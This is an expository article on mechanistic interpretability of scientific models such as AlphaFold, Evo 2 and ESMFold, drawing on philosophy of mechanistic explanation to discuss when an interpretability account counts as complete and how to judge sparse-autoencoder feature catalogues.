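# When an Interpretability Result Fully Explains a Scientific Model

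## Scientific models and the tools for looking inside them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks turn inputs into outputs. Researchers read and alter the numbers inside a network to try to work out the procedure it follows. Most of them study language models, the systems behind chatbots. Others study scientific models, which here means networks trained on data from a particular science, such as protein sequences, genomes, gene expression in cells or the paths of moving bodies. Researchers may study a scientific model to learn how the network works or to learn how proteins and cells work, and a published claim to have explained the model can mean either. The evidence for such claims ranges from a correlation to a tested account of the whole computation.

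### Three scientific models

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers in it, the weights. Engineers choose the general form of the function, and training fixes the weights. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write the network as f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ stands for all the weights together, and give the basic training step as

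θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

Here L is the error on the training data, ∇L is the direction in which that error rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Training repeats the step many times, and the error falls. No one specifies the procedure that the trained network ends up using.

AlphaFold 2, released by DeepMind in 2021, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. Determining one structure in the laboratory takes months to years, and by then experimenters had determined around 100,000, while billions of sequences were known. In CASP14, a community test of prediction methods, AlphaFold's accuracy was competitive with experiment in a majority of cases, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. The database of its predictions covers more than 200 million proteins, according to King's *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*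 (2026).

Evo 2 is a genome model. Its developers trained it on 9 trillion base pairs of DNA, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). Given a stretch of DNA, it learns to predict the next nucleotide (letter), just as a language model predicts the next word. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* describes how a model of this type compresses genomic information into internal representations to do this, without labels that mark where a gene begins or what it does. The larger version of Evo 2 has 40 billion weights and can take in a million letters at once, according to *From rules to foundation models*, a review of methods for designing RNA drugs.

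A mass on a spring is a much smaller example. Its position x obeys the equation ẍ + 2γẋ + ω₀²x = 0, where γ is the damping and ω₀ the natural frequency. In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) trained small transformers (the type of network that language models use) on 5,000 simulated series of 65 time steps each, with the damping set to zero. The networks had between one and five layers. Each predicted the next position and velocity from the earlier ones, and the predictions were accurate even on test series from outside the training range. The spring is a useful example because physicists already understand it fully, so anything unclear about the model lies in the network.

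### Why neither the weights nor the accuracy is an explanation

Simon and colleagues point out that an experimenter can record a network's every weight, intermediate value and training step, which is more access than most sciences get. They attribute the difficulty of building a theory of deep learning to the complexity of how these parts interact. The same difficulty arises in understanding a single network. Evo 2's 40 billion weights completely specify its arithmetic, but a geneticist could not learn from reading them how the network treats a gene. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) repeat the researcher Chris Olah's comparison of interpreting a network to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program, which keeps all the instructions but loses the names and structure that made them readable to a programmer.

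High accuracy does not show how a model reaches its answers either, because different procedures can give the same ones. Kantamneni and colleagues give a small example. Suppose that y = wx, with w unknown, and that a network is given x₁ = 2, y₁ = 6 and x₂ = 5 and must predict y₂. It could divide y₁ by x₁ to get w = 3, then multiply by 5. It could also divide x₂ by x₁ to get 2.5, then multiply by 6. Only the first route computes w, but both give 15, and they agree for all other numbers too, so no test of the network's answers could show which route it takes.

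The spring network poses the same problem, with more possible methods. The exact rule for the next state multiplies the present position and velocity by e^(AΔt), where A is the 2 × 2 matrix that holds γ and ω₀ and Δt is the time step. A network could apply this rule directly. It could also approximate the rule by adding up the first few terms of the series 1 + AΔt + (AΔt)²/2 + …, which approaches e^(AΔt) as the number of terms grows, or by combining values from several earlier steps. For small time steps, these methods give nearly the same predictions.

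In larger models, the alternatives include shortcuts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, stress that two networks can give identical outputs on a test even if one relies on robust features and the other on accidental regularities in the data. There is evidence of this problem in structural biology. Co-folding models predict how a protein and a small molecule, the ligand, fit together, and they score well on standard benchmarks. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, researchers mutated the binding site or changed the ligand so that electric charge or lack of space should have spoiled the fit, but the models tended to keep the ligand where it had been. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* reports a related failure in models that predict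 only the protein's structure.

Tests of this kind still only compare inputs with outputs. They are strong evidence against the claim that a network has learned the physics of binding, but they do not show what it does instead. This matters in practice because other tools for protein design and drug discovery now build on these predictors. *AlphaInterp*, a study of AlphaFold 3, says that tools built on the model have a solid basis if it has learned the biophysical principles that connect sequence and structure, but may inherit its limits if it mainly matches patterns from its training examples.

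### Activations, features and circuits

To find out what a network does, researchers look at its *activations*, the numbers that it computes on the way from input to output. Weights stay the same from one input to the next, whereas activations change with every input. In a transformer they have a convenient structure. Each position in the input (an amino acid, say, or a DNA letter) has a list of numbers, and each layer adds its own results to that list:

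new list = old list + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms it at each position separately. Because their contributions add up, researchers can examine what any single component contributed and what happens without it.

Many neurons, the single numbers that make up a model's activations, respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for *features*, which are directions or other patterns across many activations that represent a property of the input. A feature in a protein model might represent "this residue lies in a helix". One common explanation for why neurons respond to unrelated things is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store many more features than they have dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. Barez and colleagues treat this hypothesis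 as unproven and point to work in which neurons with several meanings arose even though the network had enough dimensions for its features.

A *circuit* is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers propose as the source of a particular behaviour. They can draw it as a graph whose nodes are components or features and whose arrows show how information flows. Some circuits are meant to cover a whole capability, defined by a set of test inputs, while others trace the path to one output on one input. Both kinds are hypotheses, and how much confidence they deserve depends on the experiments that test them.

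### What each tool can establish

Some experiments can show that information is present in the activations. Others can show that a part of the network influences the output, or that an experimenter can control the output by manipulating that part.

A *probe* is a small predictor, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. To look for helices in a protein model, they would record its activations on proteins of known structure and train the probe to predict which residues belong to helices. If the probe succeeds on new proteins, the activations contain information about helices, but the model may not use it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which language networks encoded grammatical properties that their training task did not require.

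A probe can find only the properties researchers choose to test for. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that doesn't need such a list. It learns a large dictionary of directions φ₁, φ₂, …, called features, and approximates each activation vector h as a weighted sum, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, in which nearly all the α's are zero for any given input. Researchers then inspect the inputs that activate a feature and give it a label. Like a probe result, this is evidence that a property is present in the activations, but it is less certain because the label is a human interpretation and the dictionary is one of several possible ones.

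*Ablation* tests whether a component influences a model's output. The experimenter removes the component's contribution, or replaces it with a neutral value such as its average, and measures how the output changes. If the output gets worse, the component matters, but the test doesn't establish what the component does. Hu and colleagues describe this as the difference between causal relevance and causal role. A small effect is also hard to interpret, because later parts of a network sometimes make up for the loss.

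In *activation patching*, the experimenter runs the network on two inputs and copies some activations from the first run into the second. If the second output shifts towards the first, the copied activations carry information that makes the two outputs differ. Like ablation, patching gives evidence that the activations influence the output, but it reveals more about what they carry. *Two Stages of Folding* (2026) applied it to the protein predictor ESMFold and found that patching the middle part of the network made a hairpin appear in the predicted structure in roughly 40% of cases, while patching earlier or later parts rarely did.

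*Steering* adds a feature's direction to the activations to push the output a chosen way. When it works, it shows that the direction can control the output, but not that the network normally relies on that direction or that no other part of the network does the same job. Barez and colleagues make this point about a direction that switches a language model's refusals on and off, which may be one of several structures behind refusal. They also warn that researchers can identify a mechanism correctly and still fail to control the behaviour through it.

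### Explaining the network and explaining nature

Hu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of discovery that these tools can serve. Within-model discovery aims to find out how the network represents information and computes its output, while beyond-model discovery uses the network to learn about the domain its data came from. The two are easy to confuse because they share a vocabulary. In the sentence "we identified the mechanism of hairpin formation," for example, "mechanism" could mean a series of operations in a transformer or a series of events in a cell.

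If someone proved that the spring network multiplies each state by e^(AΔt), that would explain the network, but the spring itself moves because a force pulls it back. No one would confuse the two, because the physics is familiar. The risk of confusion is greater with proteins. A real chain folds over time under physical forces, while ESMFold passes a sequence through the 48 blocks of its middle part, and a stage in that calculation need not match any stage in the folding of the chain.

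For this reason, Hu and colleagues regard a mechanism found in a model as a source of hypotheses about the domain. Testing such a hypothesis requires evidence from outside the interpretability analysis, such as new measurements or experiments on the natural system. A network can also be useful to science even if its workings are poorly understood. King observes that predictive systems often succeed without the explicit theories that scientists have traditionally preferred. For example, biologists can check an AlphaFold structure against experiment without knowing how the network produced it.

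### The missing definition of "mechanistic"

Researchers disagree on what qualifies even for the narrower task of explaining the network. Barez and colleagues reserve "mechanistic" for analysis that works on a model's internals and supports causal claims by intervening on them. By that rule, a probe does not count until someone uses the direction it finds to change the model's behaviour. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define the field as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand. They include methods that only observe, and they note that many researchers now classify probing as mechanistic.

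Even the stricter rule covers claims of very different strength. Barez and colleagues point out that showing that an intervention changes a behaviour is a much weaker claim than showing precisely which mechanism produces it, yet papers present both as mechanistic interpretability. Philosophy of science has an older and more demanding notion of mechanism. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka quote William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen, who define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function in virtue of its component parts, their operations and their organisation. By this definition, an ablation that damages the output shows that a part matters, but not what the part does or how it works with the others.

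Simon and colleagues state that the field does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description", although they point to a recent proposal in causal terms. They find that the field instead relies on the working assumptions that activations hold the values of internal variables, that successive layers combine these variables in circuits, and that the circuits together implement algorithms which people can understand at some level. These assumptions are a reasonable guide to where to look, but they do not specify how much of the network a description has to cover, or how closely it has to match what the network does, before the network counts as explained.

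## Stating what is to be explained and what a complete answer must contain

Long before neural networks, biologists had to decide how much a description of a mechanism must cover, and philosophers of science have studied how they do it. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, summarises a view common among these philosophers, that an explanation must communicate facts about how the system works through a largely accurate representation. On this view, a model that only predicts the system's behaviour does not explain it, however good its predictions are.

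### Equations that fitted without explaining

Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain* (2006), illustrates the point with the action potential, the brief electrical pulse that carries signals along a nerve cell. At rest, the voltage across the cell's membrane is about −60 to −70 millivolts. During a pulse the membrane lets sodium and potassium ions through for a moment, and the voltage shoots up to roughly +35 millivolts before dropping below its resting value. In 1952 the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published an equation for the total current I across the membrane of the squid's giant axon:

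I = C_M dV/dt + G_K n⁴(V − V_K) + G_Na m³h(V − V_Na) + G_l(V − V_l)

V is the voltage measured from its resting value. The C_M term is the current that charges the membrane, the G_K and G_Na terms are the potassium and sodium currents, and the last term collects small leaks of other ions. V_K, V_Na and V_l are the voltages at which the potassium, sodium and leak currents stop. Each G is the membrane's maximum conductance for that current, and n, m and h change with voltage and time and determine how much of it is available at a given moment. Hodgkin and Huxley could use this equation to derive the shape of the pulse, its threshold, its speed along the axon, the recovery period after it and several other features.

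Even so, they denied that they had explained how the membrane changes its conductance. They had a mechanism in mind, in which sodium can pass only when three activating particles are in place and a further particle is not blocking the way. On this reading, m is the probability that any one activating particle is in place, h is the probability that nothing is blocking the way, and m³h is the probability that sodium can pass. However, they could have used one variable for sodium and chose two because that made the curves easier to fit. Very different equations would probably have matched the data equally well. They wrote that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism".

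Craver agrees with them. The equations describe how the conductances change, but not why. One objection is that the equations do more than summarise data, because they make conductance depend on voltage. Craver replies that a mathematical dependence has no causal direction. One can solve the pendulum formula for either length or period, although only the length is a cause. He also gives a practical reason for distinguishing explanation from prediction. Someone who knows the mechanism can say how the system would behave in circumstances nobody has measured, and when the familiar regularities would fail. For example, the poison tetrodotoxin prevents the pulse because it blocks the channels through which sodium enters.

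A simple formula or smaller model fitted to a protein predictor's outputs has the same limitation that e^(AΔt) had for the spring networks.

### From a possible mechanism to the actual one

Craver grades accounts of a mechanism by how much they fill in. A *mechanism sketch* describes some of the parts, activities or organisation and leaves gaps. A question mark in a diagram is harmless because everyone can see the gap. Craver worries more about filler terms such as "encode", "process" and "represent", which name a task without explaining how the mechanism performs it. Readers who forget that the term is a placeholder have only an illusion of understanding. Interpretability researchers often use these words. "Layer 20 encodes contacts between residues" may be true, but it doesn't explain how the layer obtains the contacts or what later layers do with them.

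An *ideally complete* description, at the other end of the scale, includes every entity, property, activity and organisational feature relevant to every aspect of the phenomenon. Craver thinks that few if any models are ideally complete, and that people could not make much use of one that was. He therefore adds a less demanding standard, *pragmatic completeness*, which a model meets when it satisfies the demands implicit in the request for an explanation.

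He also grades accounts by how well they match the real system. A *how-possibly* account describes parts that would produce the phenomenon if they existed and worked together as described. A *how-actually* account describes the real parts, activities and organisation that do produce it. For example, two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, but most people multiply in some other way. An account can therefore have no gaps and still describe the wrong mechanism.

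Hodgkin and Huxley's particles were a how-possibly sketch. In the following decades, Bertil Hille, Clay Armstrong and others proposed that ions pass through protein channels with gates. Hille recalled that at Biophysical Society meetings between 1965 and 1973, prominent scientists would ask anyone who said "channel" to declare that the word had no mechanistic implications. Such objections became harder to sustain as biochemists isolated and sequenced the channel proteins, and physiologists recorded from single channels and altered them by mutation. Some features of the 1952 equations turned out to roughly match features of the channels, but Craver regards this as luck.

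He draws on this history to identify several signs that a proposed part is real. It has a stable cluster of properties, independent methods detect it, and experimenters can use it to change other things. It also exists under the conditions the explanation covers, and it makes a difference to the phenomenon. These signs carry over well to features in a network. If a feature appears in only one sparse autoencoder's dictionary, or changes the output only when an experimenter pushes it far beyond its normal range, we have reason to doubt that the network uses it.

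Besides identifying a mechanism's real parts, an explanation must describe how they are arranged and when each one acts, because the mechanism's behaviour depends on both. Craver warns that a diagram of boxes and arrows can give a false impression of having done this, since anything can be drawn that way. A circuit diagram of a network has the same weakness if its arrows show only that one component influences another. To explain the behaviour, the researcher also has to say what passes along each arrow and what the receiving component does with it.

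### The mapping requirement

In 2011 Craver and the philosopher David Kaplan turned the contrast between redescription and explanation into a requirement called model-to-mechanism mapping, or 3M. It requires the variables in an explanatory model to correspond to components of the mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables to correspond to causal relations among those components. In *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, Siegel and Craver (2023) stress that a model has to reveal some details of the underlying mechanism but not all of them, and that 3M does not imply that adding detail always makes a model explain more. A researcher who has matched one variable to one real part of a network has therefore begun to explain the network, but may still have most of the work left to do.

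Critics such as James Woodward and Michael Rescorla have argued that mechanists must reject ordinary scientific explanations that mention no mechanism. Suppose Anna heats a balloon with a hairdryer until it pops. The ideal gas law, pV = nRT, seems to help explain why, but it leaves out the molecules. Siegel and Craver answer that the law does explain the popping, because it shows how the balloon's volume depends on the temperature that Anna changed. But if someone asks why gases expand when heated, the law only restates that fact in mathematical form.

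The equivalent questions about a protein model are easy to confuse. A biologist might ask why the predicted structure changed after a mutation, and a rule relating such mutations to changes in the output could be a good answer. If the biologist asks why the model follows that rule, the answer has to describe the model's internal operations.

Siegel and Craver also distinguish explaining a phenomenon by its history from explaining it by its parts. One can explain how the kidney controls salt concentration by describing how the kidney evolved and developed, or by describing what its parts are doing now. For a network, the history consists of the training data and the course of training. These may explain why a circuit formed, but an account of how the network produces its output can leave them out.

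### How much detail is enough

Researchers who agree on the question and have found real parts could still add detail almost without end, down to every multiplication the network performs. Opponents of the mechanistic view have argued that it implies such additions always improve an explanation. That would count heavily against the view, since scientists routinely leave out details and often explain things better as a result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver has denied the charge, pointing out that he had always accepted pragmatic reasons for omission. The notes add that this raises further questions about what an "ideal" explanation is. If no one would want to read the ideal description, it is of little help in deciding when to stop adding detail.

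In their fuller reply, published in 2020, Craver and Kaplan argue that only relevant details improve an explanation, and that relevance depends on a contrast between a fact and some alternative, called a *foil*. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* illustrates this with Adam and the apple. To ask why Adam ate the apple is to ask why this happened instead of some foil. If the foil is that Satan ate it, the answer must include a relevant difference between Adam and Satan. "Because he was hungry" may answer the question with one foil but not with another. On this approach, a complete explanation includes everything that makes the difference between the fact and its foil, and it may omit whatever would have been the same in both cases.

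Kohár and Krickel (2020), in *Compare and Contrast*, try to rescue the contrast approach, but they argue that the reply needs repair. They raise three problems with treating contrasts as the things that mechanisms explain, one of which is that doing so appears to multiply mechanisms. They also offer answers to two challenges that remain after the repair. The first is that mechanists have not said how to determine which details are relevant to a contrast. The second is a "vertical" version of the original complaint, which says that even if an explanation need not mention more parts, it might always improve by describing the parts of those parts.

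Both challenges look easier to meet in a neural network than in a cell. Researchers can use activation patching between an input that leads to the fact and one that leads to the foil. This gives "relevant" a testable meaning, though it doesn't settle every case. The vertical regress also ends, because only the hardware lies below the network's additions and multiplications. Researchers still have to choose how far down to go.

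The philosophers Robert Batterman and Collin Rice make the more radical argument that some highly simplified models, which they call *minimal models*, can explain systems without representing their parts. For example, fluids made of quite different molecules flow in similar patterns, and a crude simulation of particles hopping on a grid produces similar patterns too. In their view, we explain the pattern by showing why the differences between these systems do not matter to it. *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* applies Batterman's account to a mathematical model from neuroscience and argues that the model's explanation does not fit Kaplan and Craver's framework.

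The requirements for a complete explanation of a scientific model depend heavily on whether the question is about one network or many. If protein predictors with different weights and designs all make the same mistake, showing that their differences are irrelevant to it could be the best explanation available. But this would not explain how any particular predictor arrives at the mistake. An explanation of ESMFold must describe ESMFold's own parts, and Craver and Kaplan's contrasts are the more useful guide to how many of them to include.

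### Evidence that nothing is missing

Philosophers' standards for completeness specify what an explanation should contain, but not how to show that it does. In *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations*, Baetu (2015) argues that scientists can test completeness with a mathematical simulation. They build the simulation only from the components in the explanation, with the properties, activities and organisation it gives them, and check whether these are sufficient to produce the phenomenon. If the simulation fails, the explanation is missing something or contains an error.

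The same test works for a network. A researcher can write the proposed mechanism as a program and run it on the inputs in question. Writing the program exposes filler terms, because a computer cannot execute "encodes the fold", so the programmer has to specify the calculation or admit to a gap. A program that reproduces the behaviour gives a how-possibly account, since it shows that a mechanism of this kind could produce that behaviour. For a how-actually account, the researcher still has to compare the program's steps with the network's.

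### Conditions for explaining a network

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adapts this philosophical work to neural networks. It proposes that an explanation counts as mechanistic interpretability only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A *model-level* explanation covers the network itself but not the software around it. AlphaFold 2, for example, uses related sequences that separate programs have found in databases. A complete explanation of the network could therefore leave out why a prediction improved when the search returned better sequences. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge this as a limit of the field, because people use whole systems.

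An *ontic* explanation refers to things that really exist in the network, rather than idealisations that only help people predict its behaviour. A *causal-mechanistic* explanation follows the process from input to output with no unexplained gaps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast this with explanations by statistical association, by general law and by purpose. Saying that the heart is for pumping blood gives its purpose without describing how it pumps. Similarly, "this part of the network is for finding helices" does not describe how the part finds them. An explanation is *falsifiable* if some possible observation would count against it. The claim that a layer "processes structural information" hardly meets this condition, since it is difficult to think of a result that would contradict it.

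Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two meanings of faithfulness. An explanation has *behavioural faithfulness* if it produces the same outputs as the model. To have *explanatory faithfulness*, it must also match the model's internal steps. Under their definition, for a model M and a set of inputs D, an explanation gives an intermediate state sᵢ for each layer i and is faithful to the extent that these states closely match the model's activations xᵢ on inputs from D. In effect, this is the distinction between how-possibly and how-actually accounts in measurable terms. Researchers must still choose what counts as close. An account that mentions only a few variables also needs a rule for reading those variables from the activations, since it doesn't predict the activations in full.

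These conditions establish what kind of explanation to look for. Hu and colleagues address how to reach one from interpretability results, beginning with measurement. The result of an activation patching experiment, for instance, can change with how the experimenter corrupts the input and with the output metric. They also treat the *explanatory object*, the kind of thing that does the explaining, as a hypothesis. It might be a single neuron, a feature, a circuit or a pattern across many neurons. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still read task information from the neural population after excluding every neuron that responded selectively to the task. A search for selective neurons alone would have missed this information.

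Hu and colleagues ask researchers who have a candidate object to establish its use, its role and its place in the organisation. In human vision, scientists can decode an object's category from activity in many brain areas, but only some of these representations predict how people categorise it. An intervention can mislead researchers about a part's role even when the part clearly matters. Briefly silencing one song area in a zebra finch's brain impairs the bird's singing at once, whereas permanent damage to the same area causes only a temporary loss. The sudden silencing also disturbs circuits downstream, so the immediate effect does not show what the area itself contributes.

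An experiment on mice gives an example of evidence about organisation. Before a delayed movement, neurons in both halves of the brain show activity that predicts the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity pattern quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, the pattern had not recovered by the end of the delay. The comparison supported an organisation in which either side can maintain the activity and help restore it in the other. Silencing one side alone could not have established this organisation.

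Hu and colleagues' last principle is to look for what stays the same when conditions change. Researchers have found circuits in language models whose algorithm stays fairly consistent across training and model size, even when the components that carry it out change. Separately trained sparse autoencoders can also produce different features that span much the same space. Results like these may show that the original explanatory object was the wrong one, in which case the inquiry starts again with a better candidate.

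Neither set of proposals includes a criterion for when an explanation is finished. Hu and colleagues do say that researchers should specify the behaviour precisely enough to determine what kind of organisation an explanation must capture, which in practice means writing the target down.

### Writing out the target

"How does the model fold proteins?" is too vague for anyone to judge an answer, because the model and the proteins are unspecified and "fold" could mean a calculation or a physical process. Patching experiments on ESMFold suggest a more manageable question about hairpins. In a hairpin, two neighbouring stretches of the protein chain run side by side in opposite directions, joined by a tight turn. The table gives one possible target, with illustrative numbers. A research team would need to fix such numbers before testing its account.

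| Element | Written-out target |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | ESMFold's predicted structure has a hairpin at a marked position, according to a fixed geometric rule |
| Contrast | A hairpin at that position rather than a helix |
| Input set | 2,000 natural sequences of under 200 amino acids, half with a predicted hairpin at the marked position and half with a helix, plus mutated versions for which the model still predicts one or the other; 500 of the natural sequences, with their mutated versions, are for testing only |
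| Level of description | Variables in the activations of the 48 middle blocks, and the operations that change them from block to block |
| Error tolerance | As a program, the account agrees with ESMFold on 95% of the test sequences, and on 90% after an experimenter makes the same change to a variable in both |
| What may be left out | How the language model at the front prepares the input, how the final stage calculates coordinates, how training produced the weights, and how real proteins fold |

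Some of these choices follow from Craver's advice on describing a phenomenon. He asks for the conditions that prevent it as well as those that produce it, and the mutated sequences serve that purpose here. He also asks how the phenomenon changes with background conditions and how it behaves under artificial ones. Physiologists learned much about the action potential by fixing the membrane's voltage, which never happens in a living animal. Changing a variable inside ESMFold is similarly useful, because two accounts that give the same predictions for every natural sequence can still give different predictions for the altered network.

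Side effects matter too. When a sodium channel opens, a small electric charge moves within it. This movement has no apparent use in signalling, but any correct account of the channel has to explain it. ESMFold produces a confidence score along with each structure. The target in the table does not require explaining that score, but a more ambitious target would.

Every element of the target affects how much a complete explanation must contain. If the behaviour were the position of every atom, the explanation would have to cover the twist of the strands and the exact shape of the turn, which a yes-or-no question about a hairpin doesn't require. The contrast with helices shortens the explanation further, because it can omit anything the network does identically for hairpins and helices. A different foil would make some of that relevant again. For example, to explain why the network predicts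 a hairpin here rather than one residue further along, a team would have to find out how it aligns the two strands.

Restricting the inputs saves even more effort. With only one sequence, the word "hairpin" would reproduce the output perfectly. On sequences from a single protein family, a network might recognise the hairpin from one short motif, and an account of how it detects that motif could be complete for that family but might fail on the next.

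A coarser level of description also makes an account shorter. "The early blocks collect information about the sequence and the later blocks turn it into distances" might be true and cover all 48 blocks, but it would leave every operation unspecified. Treating the 48 blocks as one unit would leave only a table of inputs and outputs, which Craver would call a redescription of the behaviour. The list of permitted omissions can hide just as much. If the output of ESMFold's language model already encodes where the hairpins are, the middle blocks may only pass that information on. An account of those blocks could then meet the target in full without explaining how the network recognises a hairpin.

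The error tolerance needs to be set carefully, because an account can meet it without fully explaining the model. If 80% of the test sequences had hairpins, an account that always answered "hairpin" would agree with the model 80% of the time and pass a 75% threshold without describing any mechanism. With equal numbers of hairpins and helices, the same account would score 50%. Averages can also hide a missing part of the explanation. With 500 natural test sequences, a 95% threshold allows 25 disagreements. The account may be only slightly imprecise if these are scattered at random, but if all 25 involve the same unusual type of turn, the network probably handles that type in a way that the account leaves out.

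Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard this dependence on human choices as unavoidable. They cite a principle they call Dmitry's Koan, that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that one must also choose the metric that defines precision. A team that wants to steer a model roughly may need less detail than one that has to guarantee its behavior. A narrow target is therefore legitimate if the claim is equally narrow. "We have explained how ESMFold's middle blocks choose between hairpins and helices in short natural proteins" could be a true and complete result, but it would not follow that we have explained how ESMFold folds proteins.

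The order of work matters for the same reason. Suppose a team's account agrees with the model on 88% of the test sequences, and the team then removes the family with most of the failures. Agreement might rise above 95%, but the team has chosen an easier question after seeing the results. To support the narrower claim, it would need to write down the new input set and test the account on sequences it didn't use to choose that set.

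## What feature catalogues and maps establish

Few research teams start with a question as specific as the hairpin one. More often, they look inside a scientific model and publish either a catalogue of features with biological names, such as "zinc finger" or "exon boundary", or a map in which distances between activations match a known arrangement of the inputs. The strength of this evidence depends on how the researchers chose the names and what they compared the matches with.

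### From activations to a named feature

Several later catalogues adopt the method that Simon and Zou (2024) introduced in *InterPLM*. They studied a small version of ESM-2, a language model for proteins, with six layers and 320 activations per amino acid in each layer. They ran 5 million protein sequences through it, recorded the activations and trained sparse autoencoders on them, each with 10,240 features. In outline, training minimised

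‖x − x′‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

where x is the list of activations for one amino acid, x′ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of that list, fᵢ(x) is the value of feature i, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term makes the reconstruction accurate, and the second keeps most features at zero.

To name the features, Simon and Zou used Swiss-Prot, a reviewed database that records which amino acids belong to a binding site, a domain (a distinct unit of the protein chain) and so on. They compared every feature with 433 such concepts across 50,000 proteins, and counted a feature as firing on an amino acid if the feature's value there exceeded a threshold.

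Two numbers describe how well a feature matches a concept. *Precision* is the fraction of the amino acids on which the feature fires that have the annotation. *Recall* is normally the fraction of annotated amino acids on which the feature fires, but this penalises a feature that marks only the key part of a long domain. Simon and Zou therefore define recall as the fraction of annotated domains in which the feature fires at least once. The domain-level *F1 score* combines the two:

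F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a feature fires on 100 amino acids and 90 of them lie in zinc fingers, its precision is 0.9. If the proteins contain 50 zinc fingers and the feature fires in 30 of them, its recall is 0.6, and its F1 score is 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.72.

Calculating recall by domain instead of by amino acid can greatly change the score. One of Simon and Zou's features fires on two positions in each of the test set's 45 tyrosine recombinases, a family of enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. Its recall is 0.011 by amino acid and 1 by domain. The domain figure is a fairer measure of the feature, but the label then needs careful reading, because "tyrosine recombinase domain" refers to hundreds of amino acids and the feature fires on only two of them.

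Simon and Zou compared 10,240 features per layer with 433 concepts at five thresholds. That makes about 22 million possible matches per layer, and some will look good by luck. They therefore selected matches on half the proteins and counted only those that also had an F1 above 0.5 on the other half. However, they do not report keeping related proteins in the same half, and a feature that fires on one member of a protein family will probably fire on its relatives.

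### What the counts are compared with

In the layer with the most matches, 2,548 features passed this test. Simon and Zou scored ESM-2's individual neurons in the same way and found at most 46 matches per layer. The features covered up to 143 different concepts, compared with 15 for the neurons. Simon and Zou consider the difference strong evidence that ESM-2 stores concepts in superposition.

The raw counts exaggerate the difference, because the autoencoder has 32 times as many features as the layer has neurons. The shares are closer, at about 25% of features (2,548 of 10,240) and about 14% of neurons (46 of 320). The increase from 15 concepts to 143 is more impressive, although a larger set of candidates has more chances to match each concept. Scoring 10,240 random directions in the same activations would show how much of the increase comes from the number of candidates alone.

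The choice of baseline also matters in work on co-folding models. Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *PairSAE*, studied Boltz-2, which also predicts how tightly the ligand binds. Boltz-2 keeps activations for every pair of positions as well as for every single position. A complex with 300 positions has 90,000 ordered pairs, so finding separate features for each pair would be impractical. PairSAE instead compresses the pair activations into a summary for each position, then learns 16,384 features per position, from which it reconstructs both the pair and the single-position activations.

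Migliorini and colleagues tested two layers of Boltz-2. At the better layer, 29.1% of concepts had a feature with an F1 of at least 0.5 when they counted recall by position, and 53.2% did when they counted it by whole complex. The baseline figures were 0.8% and 19.7%, but they came from the neurons of a larger version of ESM-2, a different model that receives only protein sequences. The gap could therefore come from the autoencoder or from richer information in Boltz-2. Scoring Boltz-2's own neurons would have distinguished between these explanations.

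### What a correct label leaves open

A correct label describes when a feature fires but, like a successful probe, doesn't show what computes the feature, what uses it or whether the output depends on it. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of methods for interpreting genetic variants, makes a similar point about attention. In some parts of protein language models, up to 63% of the strongest attention links join amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance, but the models may not rely on structure for their predictions. Simon and Zou ran a few steering experiments but did not establish how ESM-2's features combine into circuits that predict contacts or binding sites.

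A label can also be too specific. Simon and Zou describe three features that matched the barrel-shaped part of TonB-dependent receptors, a family of proteins in bacterial outer membranes. One had an F1 of 0.998 and fired almost only on that family. The other two, with F1 scores of 0.793 and 0.611, fired on barrel-shaped proteins more broadly. A catalogue that named each feature after its best match would give all three the same name.

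Similar problems appear in genome models. In *Interpreting Evo 2*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained a dictionary on layer 26 of 32 in the 7-billion-weight version of Evo 2. It used a variant called BatchTopK, which keeps the kB largest feature values across a batch of B inputs and sets the rest to zero, so some DNA letters can have more active features than others. Goodfire found features for protein-coding sequences, for the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of genes, and for helices in the encoded proteins.

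These examples are a selection of the best. Goodfire concentrated on layer 26 because its features looked the most biologically interesting on initial inspection, and Arc Institute's public website, the *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer*, ranks features by how accurately they classify known concepts. This is a sensible way to show what an autoencoder can find, but it does not give a representative sample of what Evo 2 computes.

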